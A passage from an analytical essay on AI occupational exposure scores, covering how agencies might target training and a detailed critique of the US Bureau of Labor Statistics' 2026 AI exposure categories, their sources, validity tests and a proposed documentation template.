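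Manning and Aguirre call the most exposed quarter of workers highly exposed, which puts their cut-off at 46 percent. A cut-off set this way selects the same workers even if a rater scores every job too high by the same amount. But it always labels a quarter of the workforce highly exposed, whether AI can help with almost nothing or almost everything. It suits a program with a fixed number of places, but it can't be used to tell the public how many workers AI could affect.

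An agency could use a lottery to allocate training places among applicants from occupations close to the cut-off, because their scores give no good reason to treat them differently. Comparing winners with losers would show whether the training works. If the lottery also included some applicants from low-exposure jobs, the agency could learn whether exposed workers gain more.

### Who among the exposed needs help

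Suppose a town has 1,000 workers. Of these, 400 are in exposed jobs, and 80 of the 400 would struggle to find other work if they lost theirs. The agency has 200 training places.

| How the agency assigns the 200 places | How many of the 80 get one |
|---|---|
| At random among all 1,000 workers | 16 |
| At random among the 400 exposed workers | 40 |
| First to the exposed workers least able to move | 80 |

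Using the exposure score more than doubles how many of the people who would struggle get a place. Knowing who they are doubles it again, to all 80, and leaves 120 places over. Without that knowledge, the agency would need 400 places to be sure of reaching them all.

Public employment offices have to weigh improving their predictions against paying for caseworkers to see more people. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) and *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) examine this choice for German job seekers, using models that predict who will be unemployed for more than a year, which happened to about 15 percent of those in the 2025 paper's data. In the invented town, a rough profile finds 60 of the 80, and 300 places given at random among the exposed would find as many. The profile is worth buying if it costs less than 100 extra places.

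Reaching the right people is not enough if training is the wrong help for them. A 60-year-old in a small town with no savings, for example, may need income support more than a course. Suppose all 400 exposed workers lose their jobs, there are 200 training places, and training raises the chance of finding a comparable job by 30 percentage points for the 80 and by 5 points for the rest. Giving the places to exposed workers at random would put 40 × 0.30 + 160 × 0.05 = 20 more people into comparable jobs, while giving them to the 80 first would put 80 × 0.30 + 120 × 0.05 = 30. But if training adds only 5 points for the 80 and 15 for the rest, random allocation does better, putting 26 more people into comparable jobs instead of 22.

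Manning and Aguirre found that the most exposed workers are, on average, better able than others to cope with losing a job. They covered 356 occupations with 95.9 percent of the US workforce and used the 2023 β scores, which Manning had helped to create. For each occupation they built an index of "adaptive capacity" from four measures:

- the typical worker's savings, not counting homes, businesses or vehicles
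- how similar the job's skills are to those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones
- how densely packed with jobs the places are where its workers live
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

The adaptive capacity index puts four components on a common scale, averages them with equal weights and ranks occupations from 0 to 1. Exposure and adaptive capacity correlate at 0.50. Much of this correlation comes from savings, which correlate with exposure at 0.59, compared with 0.23 for transferable skills.

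*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce studied, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, that group would number about 9.3 million. Its members are mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, and 86 percent are women. Marketing managers and general secretaries have almost the same exposure, 60 and 59 percent, but marketing managers are at the top of the capacity ranking and secretaries are at the 14th percentile.

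An agency that funded every highly exposed occupation equally would therefore spend most of its money on people who could probably manage without it. This conclusion is fairly safe because the positive correlation survived many changes to the index, but the position of any single occupation is less certain. The equal weights are a convention, and Manning and Aguirre did not check the finished index against what happened to people who lost their jobs. The studies supporting its components also sometimes conflict. One cited study found that graduates lost 20 percent of their pay after being laid off and high school dropouts lost 3 percent, while another found smaller losses among the better educated.

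Most of those studies also followed layoffs that happened in isolation. If AI removed many kinds of clerical job at once, a secretary's skills would transfer mainly to other jobs that were disappearing. An occupation's average can also be far from a particular worker's situation. Manning and colleagues compare a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco who has worked in several industries with a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small company. They suggest using the index to target support and simplify eligibility. It would be safer to use the index to choose which occupations to contact, then ask applicants about their own savings and local job prospects.

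### What publishing a score can do

Published scores also reach people who will never apply to an agency. Yin told the Wall Street Journal that she would not change her job or her child's college major because of a single measure. A student interested in accounting would have good reason to agree, since Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed and Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower.

Suppose employers hire 1,000 new accountants a year, and AI will cut that to 900. If a high published exposure score leads 300 of the 1,000 students in training to quit, employers will be 200 accountants short. Accountants' pay will rise, and an economist who checks the score against wages will find that a highly exposed job did well. If employers instead respond to the score by no longer hiring beginners, it will seem to have predicted the drop in hiring. Either way, publishing the score has changed the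 outcome that researchers would use to test it.

There is little evidence that people act on published scores. In a survey experiment, Lergetporer and coauthors told randomly chosen respondents how automatable their occupations were. Respondents had tended to underestimate this, and the information raised willingness to train by five percentage points among those in highly automatable jobs. *How Do Workers Perceive the Risks from Automation*, however, found that the truck drivers most concerned about automation were also the most likely to say they would invest further in truck driving. This was not true of the drivers who knew best how little community college costs, so a score may help people more if it comes with information about alternatives.

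Arntz and coauthors told people that research had found no net effect of automation on employment. This reduced worry on average, but its effects on behavior and policy preferences depended on what people already believed, and sometimes ran in opposite directions. All three studies concern automation in general. Nobody seems to have followed people who saw an AI exposure score to find out whether they changed jobs or courses.

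Some of the people who produce or use the scores have a stake in the results. Lund and colleagues, who also work for an AI company, note that a team led by OpenAI produced the 2023 scores. A high score suggests to investors that AI can do a great deal of paid work, but it may also attract regulation, so it is hard to say whether an AI developer would want scores to be high or low. A stake in the results does not prove bias, and outsiders could rerun the 2023 procedure because the rubric is published. Employers who want to cut staff for other reasons can cite a high score as an excuse. Once training money depends on the score, professional associations will have a stake too. An association whose members score 0.48 would have a reason to press for more paperwork to be included in their O\*NET task list.

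### What to do in the meantime

In IZA World of Labor, Yin advises researchers to report the range of plausible estimates, and governments not to set training priorities from one model's figures. The range can help an agency sort occupations, though it can't settle whom to fund. The agency could fund occupations that score above the cut-off whichever model does the rating, and survey workers in those where the ratings conflict, such as accounting. But ratings can agree because the models share an error.

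Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* calls the scores "conjecture" rather than measurement. It accepts them as a rough guide to where AI is entering the labor market, which could help target support. It also argues that nobody can know whether the scores are correct, because there is no evidence to compare them with. That caution is justified for job loss but goes too far for AI use, since Bick and colleagues found that the upper-bound 2023 score explains half of the variation in use between occupations.

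Narayanan and Kapoor (2025, as reported by Lund and colleagues) prefer "no regret" policies that are worth having however AI develops, such as stronger worker protections, more technical expertise in government and early-warning systems. These don't require a validated forecast, but they don't help an office with 200 places decide whom to admit. The office could select people by income, which doesn't require a forecast either. *A Future That Works*, from the workforce organization JFF, proposes a tax credit for training workers who earn $82,000 or less. Income is easy to verify and doesn't depend on a rater, but an income limit would spread the money over roofers and cashiers as well as clerks.

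Lund and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what would trigger a response. An agency might commit to opening a program once unemployment claims in an occupation group have risen for two quarters in a row. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* similarly combines frequent data collection with plans for a rapid response. With a trigger like this, exposure scores would only be needed to choose which occupations to watch. But claims rise after people have lost their jobs, and they miss graduates who never got one.

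Waiting for better evidence can also hurt workers. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about job losses is "no excuse" for failing to help workers today. The strength of this argument depends on p, the chance of job loss. Suppose a $5,000 course saves $20,000 in pay for each worker who later loses their job. Training everyone in the occupation now has an expected gain of 20,000p − 5,000 dollars per worker, which is positive if p is above 25 percent. If the agency waits and trains only those who lose their jobs, the course may save each of them just $12,000, because they have already gone months without pay. The expected gain is then 7,000p dollars per worker, since the agency spends nothing on workers who keep their jobs.

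Training now is better than waiting only if p is above about 38 percent. Between 25 and 38 percent, training now is better than doing nothing but worse than waiting. An exposure score does not provide p, so an agency that wants to act early has to estimate it from other evidence. The agency needs much less certainty to offer inexpensive help, such as career advice for secretaries, than to take a step that is hard to undo, such as closing the only court reporting course in the state.

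## A worked case: the US government's AI exposure categories

On August 27, 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) put every occupation in its employment projections into one of four AI exposure categories: low, moderate, high or very high. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations are rated "very high," including customer service representatives and web developers. An official label is likely to reach people who have never heard of the research behind it, and agencies have begun planning for the new categories. In *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*, the California Employment Development Department says it is combining measures like these with state employment data to monitor the labor market. It also mentions nearly $750,000 for an AI workforce strategy covering the 45 local boards that provide job training.

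### From five sources to four categories

BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes the method, which has six steps:

1. BLS took scores from five outside sources. Three are theoretical, meaning that they estimate what AI could do: the scores of Felten, Raj and Seamans, of Eloundou and colleagues, and of Eisfeldt and colleagues. Two are "observed," because they draw on records of AI use: Anthropic's measure, from Claude, and Microsoft's, from Copilot.
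2. It turned each score into a percentile rank, the share of occupations in that source with a strictly lower score.
3. Eloundou and colleagues publish six versions of their scores, three from human raters and three from GPT-4. BLS ranked occupations on all six and took the median.
4. It filled gaps by predicting a missing rank from the other sources and from the occupation's broad group.
5. It calculated two numbers for each occupation, the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two observed ranks.
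6. A clustering algorithm, which groups points that lie close together, sorted the pairs of numbers into four categories.

By taking the median of all six versions, BLS avoids choosing how much credit to give tasks that need extra software.

Percentile ranks put very different measures on a common scale, but they keep only the order of occupations. The top occupation gets a rank close to 1 whether AI can help with 90 percent of its tasks or 20 percent. Ties can also cause jumps in rank. Every occupation that scores zero on Anthropic's measure gets a rank of 0, because no score is lower. If 300 of 800 occupations score zero, one that passes the usage threshold on a single minor task moves from 0 to about 0.37. The median of two numbers is their average, so the occupation's observed rank rises by half that, or about 0.19.

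Clustering works best when there are gaps between groups. Percentile ranks are evenly spread within each source, apart from ties, so there may be few gaps, and the algorithm may have to separate occupations with similar ranks. The "very high" category contains 206 of 831 occupations, about a quarter. Splitting evenly spread points into four groups would give roughly this share whatever AI could do, so the count doesn't measure how many occupations AI affects strongly.

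Each occupation has two ranks, although the category names suggest a single scale. One occupation might have a theoretical rank of 0.90 and an observed rank of 0.20, while another has 0.55 on both. BLS describes "low" and "very high" occupations as ones where the theoretical and observed measures broadly agree. It does not explain how it uses the two middle categories for occupations where the measures conflict.

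BLS had to predict 211 of the 4,155 possible ranks (831 occupations across five sources). Those 211 belong to just 75 occupations, which are missing an average of 2.8 ranks out of five. For these occupations, most of the apparent agreement between sources may come from the prediction method. If an occupation is missing both usage measures, its "observed" rank is not based on any observations of that occupation.

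### What BLS rules out

BLS states the limits of its categories more plainly than most index makers do: "An exposure category is not a forecast of employment growth or decline." It adds that the categories do not estimate wages, productivity, the probability of AI adoption or how many workers AI will replace, and do not distinguish automation from augmentation. The ratings are relative, so they don't show whether exposure is high or low in absolute terms, and an occupation rated "low" is not necessarily safe.

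The bureau also lists weaknesses in the measurement. The theoretical sources describe AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier, the usage data may overrepresent early adopters, and most sources leave out image and video generation. All five sources treat a job as a set of separate parts, although one part that AI cannot do may delay the rest.

These limits make the categories poorly suited to career planning, which is partly why BLS published them. A student choosing a career mostly wants to know about jobs and pay, but can learn from the categories only that one occupation's work overlaps more with AI than another's. That could be a reason to learn AI tools, but not to avoid the occupation.

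BLS also defines exposure more loosely than its sources do. It describes theoretical exposure as AI's ability to "assist or complete some of the work" in an occupation. Two of the theoretical sources require AI to halve the time a task takes, and the third is based on whether an AI application is related to a human ability. The categories therefore have no single definition to test, though "more overlap than in other occupations" is close enough for a ranking.

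### Three sources, one rubric

Tracing the five sources back shows that they are less independent than their number suggests.

| Source | Part of O\*NET | Who or what judged | Link to the 2023 rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues | Abilities | Survey respondents | None |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks | Human raters and GPT-4 | Wrote it |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | Tasks | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Same question, labels and half credit |
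| Anthropic | Tasks | Claude, sorting usage records | Counts only tasks that the rubric rates as exposed |
| Microsoft | Work activities | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 | None |

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, studied how ChatGPT's release affected share prices, so they needed to measure how exposed each company's workforce was. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same rubric and 19,265 O\*NET tasks that Eloundou and colleagues used, and also gave half credit to tasks that need extra software. But their formula gives no credit to tasks that require image capabilities, which Eloundou and colleagues treat like other tasks that need added software. BLS uses a later version of these scores, which has Taska as a fourth author.

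The researchers had the model rate 100 tasks three times, and the runs agreed on at least 88 percent of them. But if each run marks 15 percent of tasks as exposed, two runs would agree on about 75 percent by chance, and 88 percent agreement would mean a kappa of roughly 0.5. In a better, external check, they combined the occupation scores into a score for each company and compared these with transcripts of calls between managers and investors. After ChatGPT's release, companies with exposed workforces became more likely to discuss generative AI, but not engineering in general. Before the release, exposure did not predict talk of generative AI. The pattern held when they excluded technology-related industries. This is good evidence that the scores identify companies with an interest in language models, but a company full of office staff might discuss ChatGPT regardless of which tasks the model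 could speed up.

Agreement between these scores and those of Eloundou and colleagues shows mainly that two OpenAI models apply the same rubric similarly. Anthropic's measure is more independent because it uses the rubric only as a filter, which removes little of the recorded use. Microsoft's measure uses no labels from the rubric, but its final version relies on GPT-5 to classify which tasks are physical. Both "observed" measures therefore depend partly on a model's ratings of what AI can do.

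Suppose an occupation ranks 0.95 in the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, 0.92 in those of Eisfeldt and colleagues and 0.90 in Anthropic's, but 0.40 in Felten's and 0.45 in Microsoft's. The average of the five is 0.72. If the three related sources count as one, with a rank of 0.92, the average falls to (0.92 + 0.40 + 0.45) ÷ 3 = 0.59. An agency that averaged published scores itself would have to choose between these figures. The lower figure is a worst case, because it treats Anthropic's measure as a copy of the rubric.

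BLS's medians protect against one odd source but not against two related ones. The median of three numbers always lies within the range of any two of them. If two theoretical ranks from the same rubric are 0.95 and 0.92, the median must be between 0.92 and 0.95, whatever the rank based on Felten's scores.

| Sources used for the invented occupation | Theoretical rank | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|
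| All five, as BLS combines them | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Without Felten and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Without Eisfeldt and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Without Anthropic | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Without Eisfeldt and colleagues or Anthropic | 0.68 | 0.45 |

Removing the one theoretical source that does not use the rubric changes almost nothing, but removing the near-copy cuts the theoretical rank by a quarter. BLS also left out Webb's patent scores, the best-known exposure index whose results conflict with those of the others.

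### Comparing occupations

The categories have to support a particular use. The least demanding use is ranking occupations, for instance to decide which ones to survey first.

| Step | Claim | Assumption | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The ranks put occupations in order of exposure | Each source follows its own rules, and medians combine them sensibly | BLS published the method, but predicted some ranks for 75 occupations | Supported, except for the 75 |
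| Generalization | Other raters would produce a similar order | Raters differ more on levels than on order | Nine models ranked British jobs similarly | Supported for occupations far apart |
| Extrapolation | Workers in higher-ranked occupations use AI more | Overlap with AI leads people to use it | Felten's scores and one version of Eloundou's each explain about half the variation in reported use | Supported |
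| Decision | The order helps a survey team choose | A wrong choice costs little | The survey itself would reveal the mistake | Supported |

The conclusion about generalization would be weaker for occupations in neighboring categories, because Yin found that models agreed much less in their rankings when they used the 2023 rubric.

If Ogut and Yin's AI-free index of office work predicts reported AI use as well as the BLS categories do, the survey team could safely use the categories but would learn little more from them than from a list of office jobs.

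### Choosing where to retrain workers

California's statement describes monitoring and does not say the categories will determine who gets training. A local board might still start with the 206 "very high" occupations because the list is official and free.

| Step | Claim | Assumption | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | "Very high" marks a distinct group of occupations | There are real gaps between the categories | Percentile ranks leave few gaps | Doubtful |
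| Generalization | An occupation would keep its category if BLS changed a source | No single source decides the category | BLS's description of the method reports no such test | Untested |
| Extrapolation | Workers in "very high" occupations are likelier to need new work | Exposure leads to lost jobs that are hard to replace | Exposed workers are on average better able to adapt | Doubtful |
| Decision | A training place does more good there than elsewhere | Exposed workers gain more from training | Low-exposure trainees also had high returns | Doubtful |

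The third claim is hard to establish even for customer service, an occupation that BLS expects to shrink. BLS's *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects a loss of 141,800 of 2.67 million customer service jobs by 2035, or about 14,000 a year. Yet BLS expects about 289,500 openings a year, because so many people leave the occupation. Employers could reach the projected decline by not replacing about one departing worker in twenty. A company that replaces its call center with software could still lay off all its call center workers at once, and they would need help. The category doesn't show which companies will do that, so a board would do better to watch for layoff notices and unemployment claims than to enroll customer service workers in general.

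A "very high" exposure rating is a reason to offer workers in an occupation career advice, but not to reserve training places for them until a lottery among applicants shows whether trainees from these occupations gain more than others.

### Forecasting job loss

BLS rules this use out, but readers are likely to try it, because the bureau published the categories together with its employment projections.

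| Step | Claim | Assumption | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A high category means that AI replaces workers | The sources separate replacing from helping | BLS says that the categories don't | Doubtful |
| Generalization | The category holds for AI over the next decade | AI's abilities change little | The theoretical sources stop at mid-2023 | Doubtful |
| Extrapolation | Higher exposure leads to fewer jobs | Demand does not grow enough to offset the time saved | BLS projects opposite trends for two "very high" occupations | Doubtful |
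| Decision | The forecast is good enough to close or open courses | Errors are small and known | Nobody has measured the errors | Untested |

Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the "very high" exposure category, yet BLS projects that by 2035 employment will fall by 5.3 percent for customer service representatives and rise by nearly 4 percent for web developers, according to TechInformed. For web developers and digital designers combined, the projected growth is 5 percent (BLS). BLS expects advances in speech and language processing to let computers handle more customer inquiries. For software, *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* expects cheaper development to bring in more customers. As with translators, the number of jobs depends on how much more work customers order when it gets cheaper, which the exposure category doesn't measure.

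The two projections show that BLS's own analysts, who consulted exposure scores, did not assume that high exposure means declining employment. The projections could be wrong, so they don't prove that the categories are useless for forecasting. Three weeks before the release, about 260 BLS staff heard research on how employment outcomes differ among occupations with similar exposure, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (2026).

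Checking whether "very high" occupations have lower projected growth on average would be a circular test of the categories, because BLS used exposure scores to choose which occupations to research. According to BLS's *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, these were the Felten scores and later those of Eloundou and colleagues, both of which are also sources for the categories.

Suppose that AI will cut employment by 5 points in 20 of 100 occupations, and that an exposure score is useless, so the 20 are spread evenly across high and low scorers. BLS researches the 25 highest-scoring occupations, finds the 5 affected ones and lowers the projections for those 5 by 5 points each. The average projection for the high scorers drops by 5 × 5 ÷ 25 = 1 point, and the average for the other 75 does not change. The score now seems to predict decline, though AI will cut employment by an average of 1 point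 in both groups.

The projections have a mixed record on new technology. In the early 2000s, BLS foresaw that digital cameras would reduce employment of photographic process workers and projected a 23.6 percent decline from 2004 to 2014. Employment fell by 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800. In the 2010s, BLS made no adjustment for self-driving trucks, and the number of truck drivers grew. It got the direction right in both cases, but its caution led it to underestimate the decline in photographic process workers by almost two-thirds. The projections also change from year to year. BLS projected that computer and mathematical employment would grow by 10.1 percent over 2024–34, but by 7.3 percent over 2025–35 (BLS).

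Actual employment data provide a better check, though there are few so far. Customer service employment fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, the Daily Herald reports, nearly as large a loss as BLS now projects for a decade. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) covers all 18 occupations that BLS had earlier flagged as exposed to AI, which have about 10 million jobs. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2 percent in total, while overall employment grew by 0.8 percent. A loss of 0.2 percent is about 20,000 jobs, so the other 17 occupations must have gained about 110,000, helped by rapid growth in medical secretaries. Users should expect such mixed results, because the exposure label covers AI both replacing workers and helping them.

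### What BLS would have to publish

BLS already has the data to complete most of the case for using the categories to compare occupations. It could start by rerunning the method without each source in turn, then without all three that depend on the 2023 rubric, and listing the occupations that change category. If only a few dozen of the 831 moved, the shared rubric would matter little in practice, but 200 moves would show that the categories largely reflect one set of judgments from early 2023.

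A second test would measure how stable the categories are. BLS could change every rank at random by as much as ratings usually vary, redo the clustering, repeat both steps 1,000 times and publish how often each occupation keeps its category. A career adviser could then treat an occupation that stays "very high" in 990 runs differently from one that does so in 520. BLS should also mark the 75 occupations whose ranks are predicted in any table that people are likely to copy.

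For the discriminant test, BLS would report how closely its categories follow an index of office work that includes no information about AI and, more importantly, whether the categories still predict AI use among jobs with similar amounts of office work. A weak result would make the categories unnecessary, though not wrong.

The government could get an independent criterion by asking a large sample of workers which tasks they use AI for, and timing a smaller sample of tasks with and without AI. The Claude and Copilot records can't serve as the criterion because the categories already use them, and projections can't either. To support using the categories for retraining, BLS would need an outcome closer to workers' need for it, such as the earnings of workers who lost jobs in each category.

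The last requirement is rules for updating and withdrawing the categories. BLS has promised the 2026–36 projections for 2027, but its description of the method gives no schedule for revising the categories. Two of the five sources belong to AI companies that could change their records or stop publishing them. That risk led researchers advising the O\*NET program to recommend relying less on outside data. BLS could keep dated versions, apply each new method to the old data so that users can separate changes in method from changes in AI, and commit to withdrawing the categories if a source goes more than two years without an update. The exact limit is a matter of judgment, but users should know it in advance.

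### A one-page template

The same information would make a case for any index. For a capability index, the "items" in the template are AI models instead of occupations, and the "sources" are tests.

| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Version | The date, the date of each source and the next planned update |
| Meaning | One sentence that defines what the index measures, precisely enough for a critic to test |
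| Use | Who will decide what with it, and which uses the maker rules out |
| Ancestry | Every source, rater, rubric and filter, with related sources counted once |
| Scoring | How observations become a score, with the arbitrary choices and the estimated values marked |
| Generalization | How many items change rank or category when the maker swaps a rater or drops a source |
| Extrapolation | How well the index predicts an outcome that it did not influence, compared with a simple rival measure |
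| Decision | The gain over the best alternative that does not use the index, and the cost of each kind of error |
| Verdicts | Supported, doubtful or untested for each of the four steps, with the evidence |
| Withdrawal | The result or date that would make the maker narrow the stated use or retire the index |

The agency that wants to act fills in the decision entry, and the index maker can fill in the rest. An agency with several uses for the index needs a separate page for each, because the verdicts change with the use, as they did for customer service representatives.
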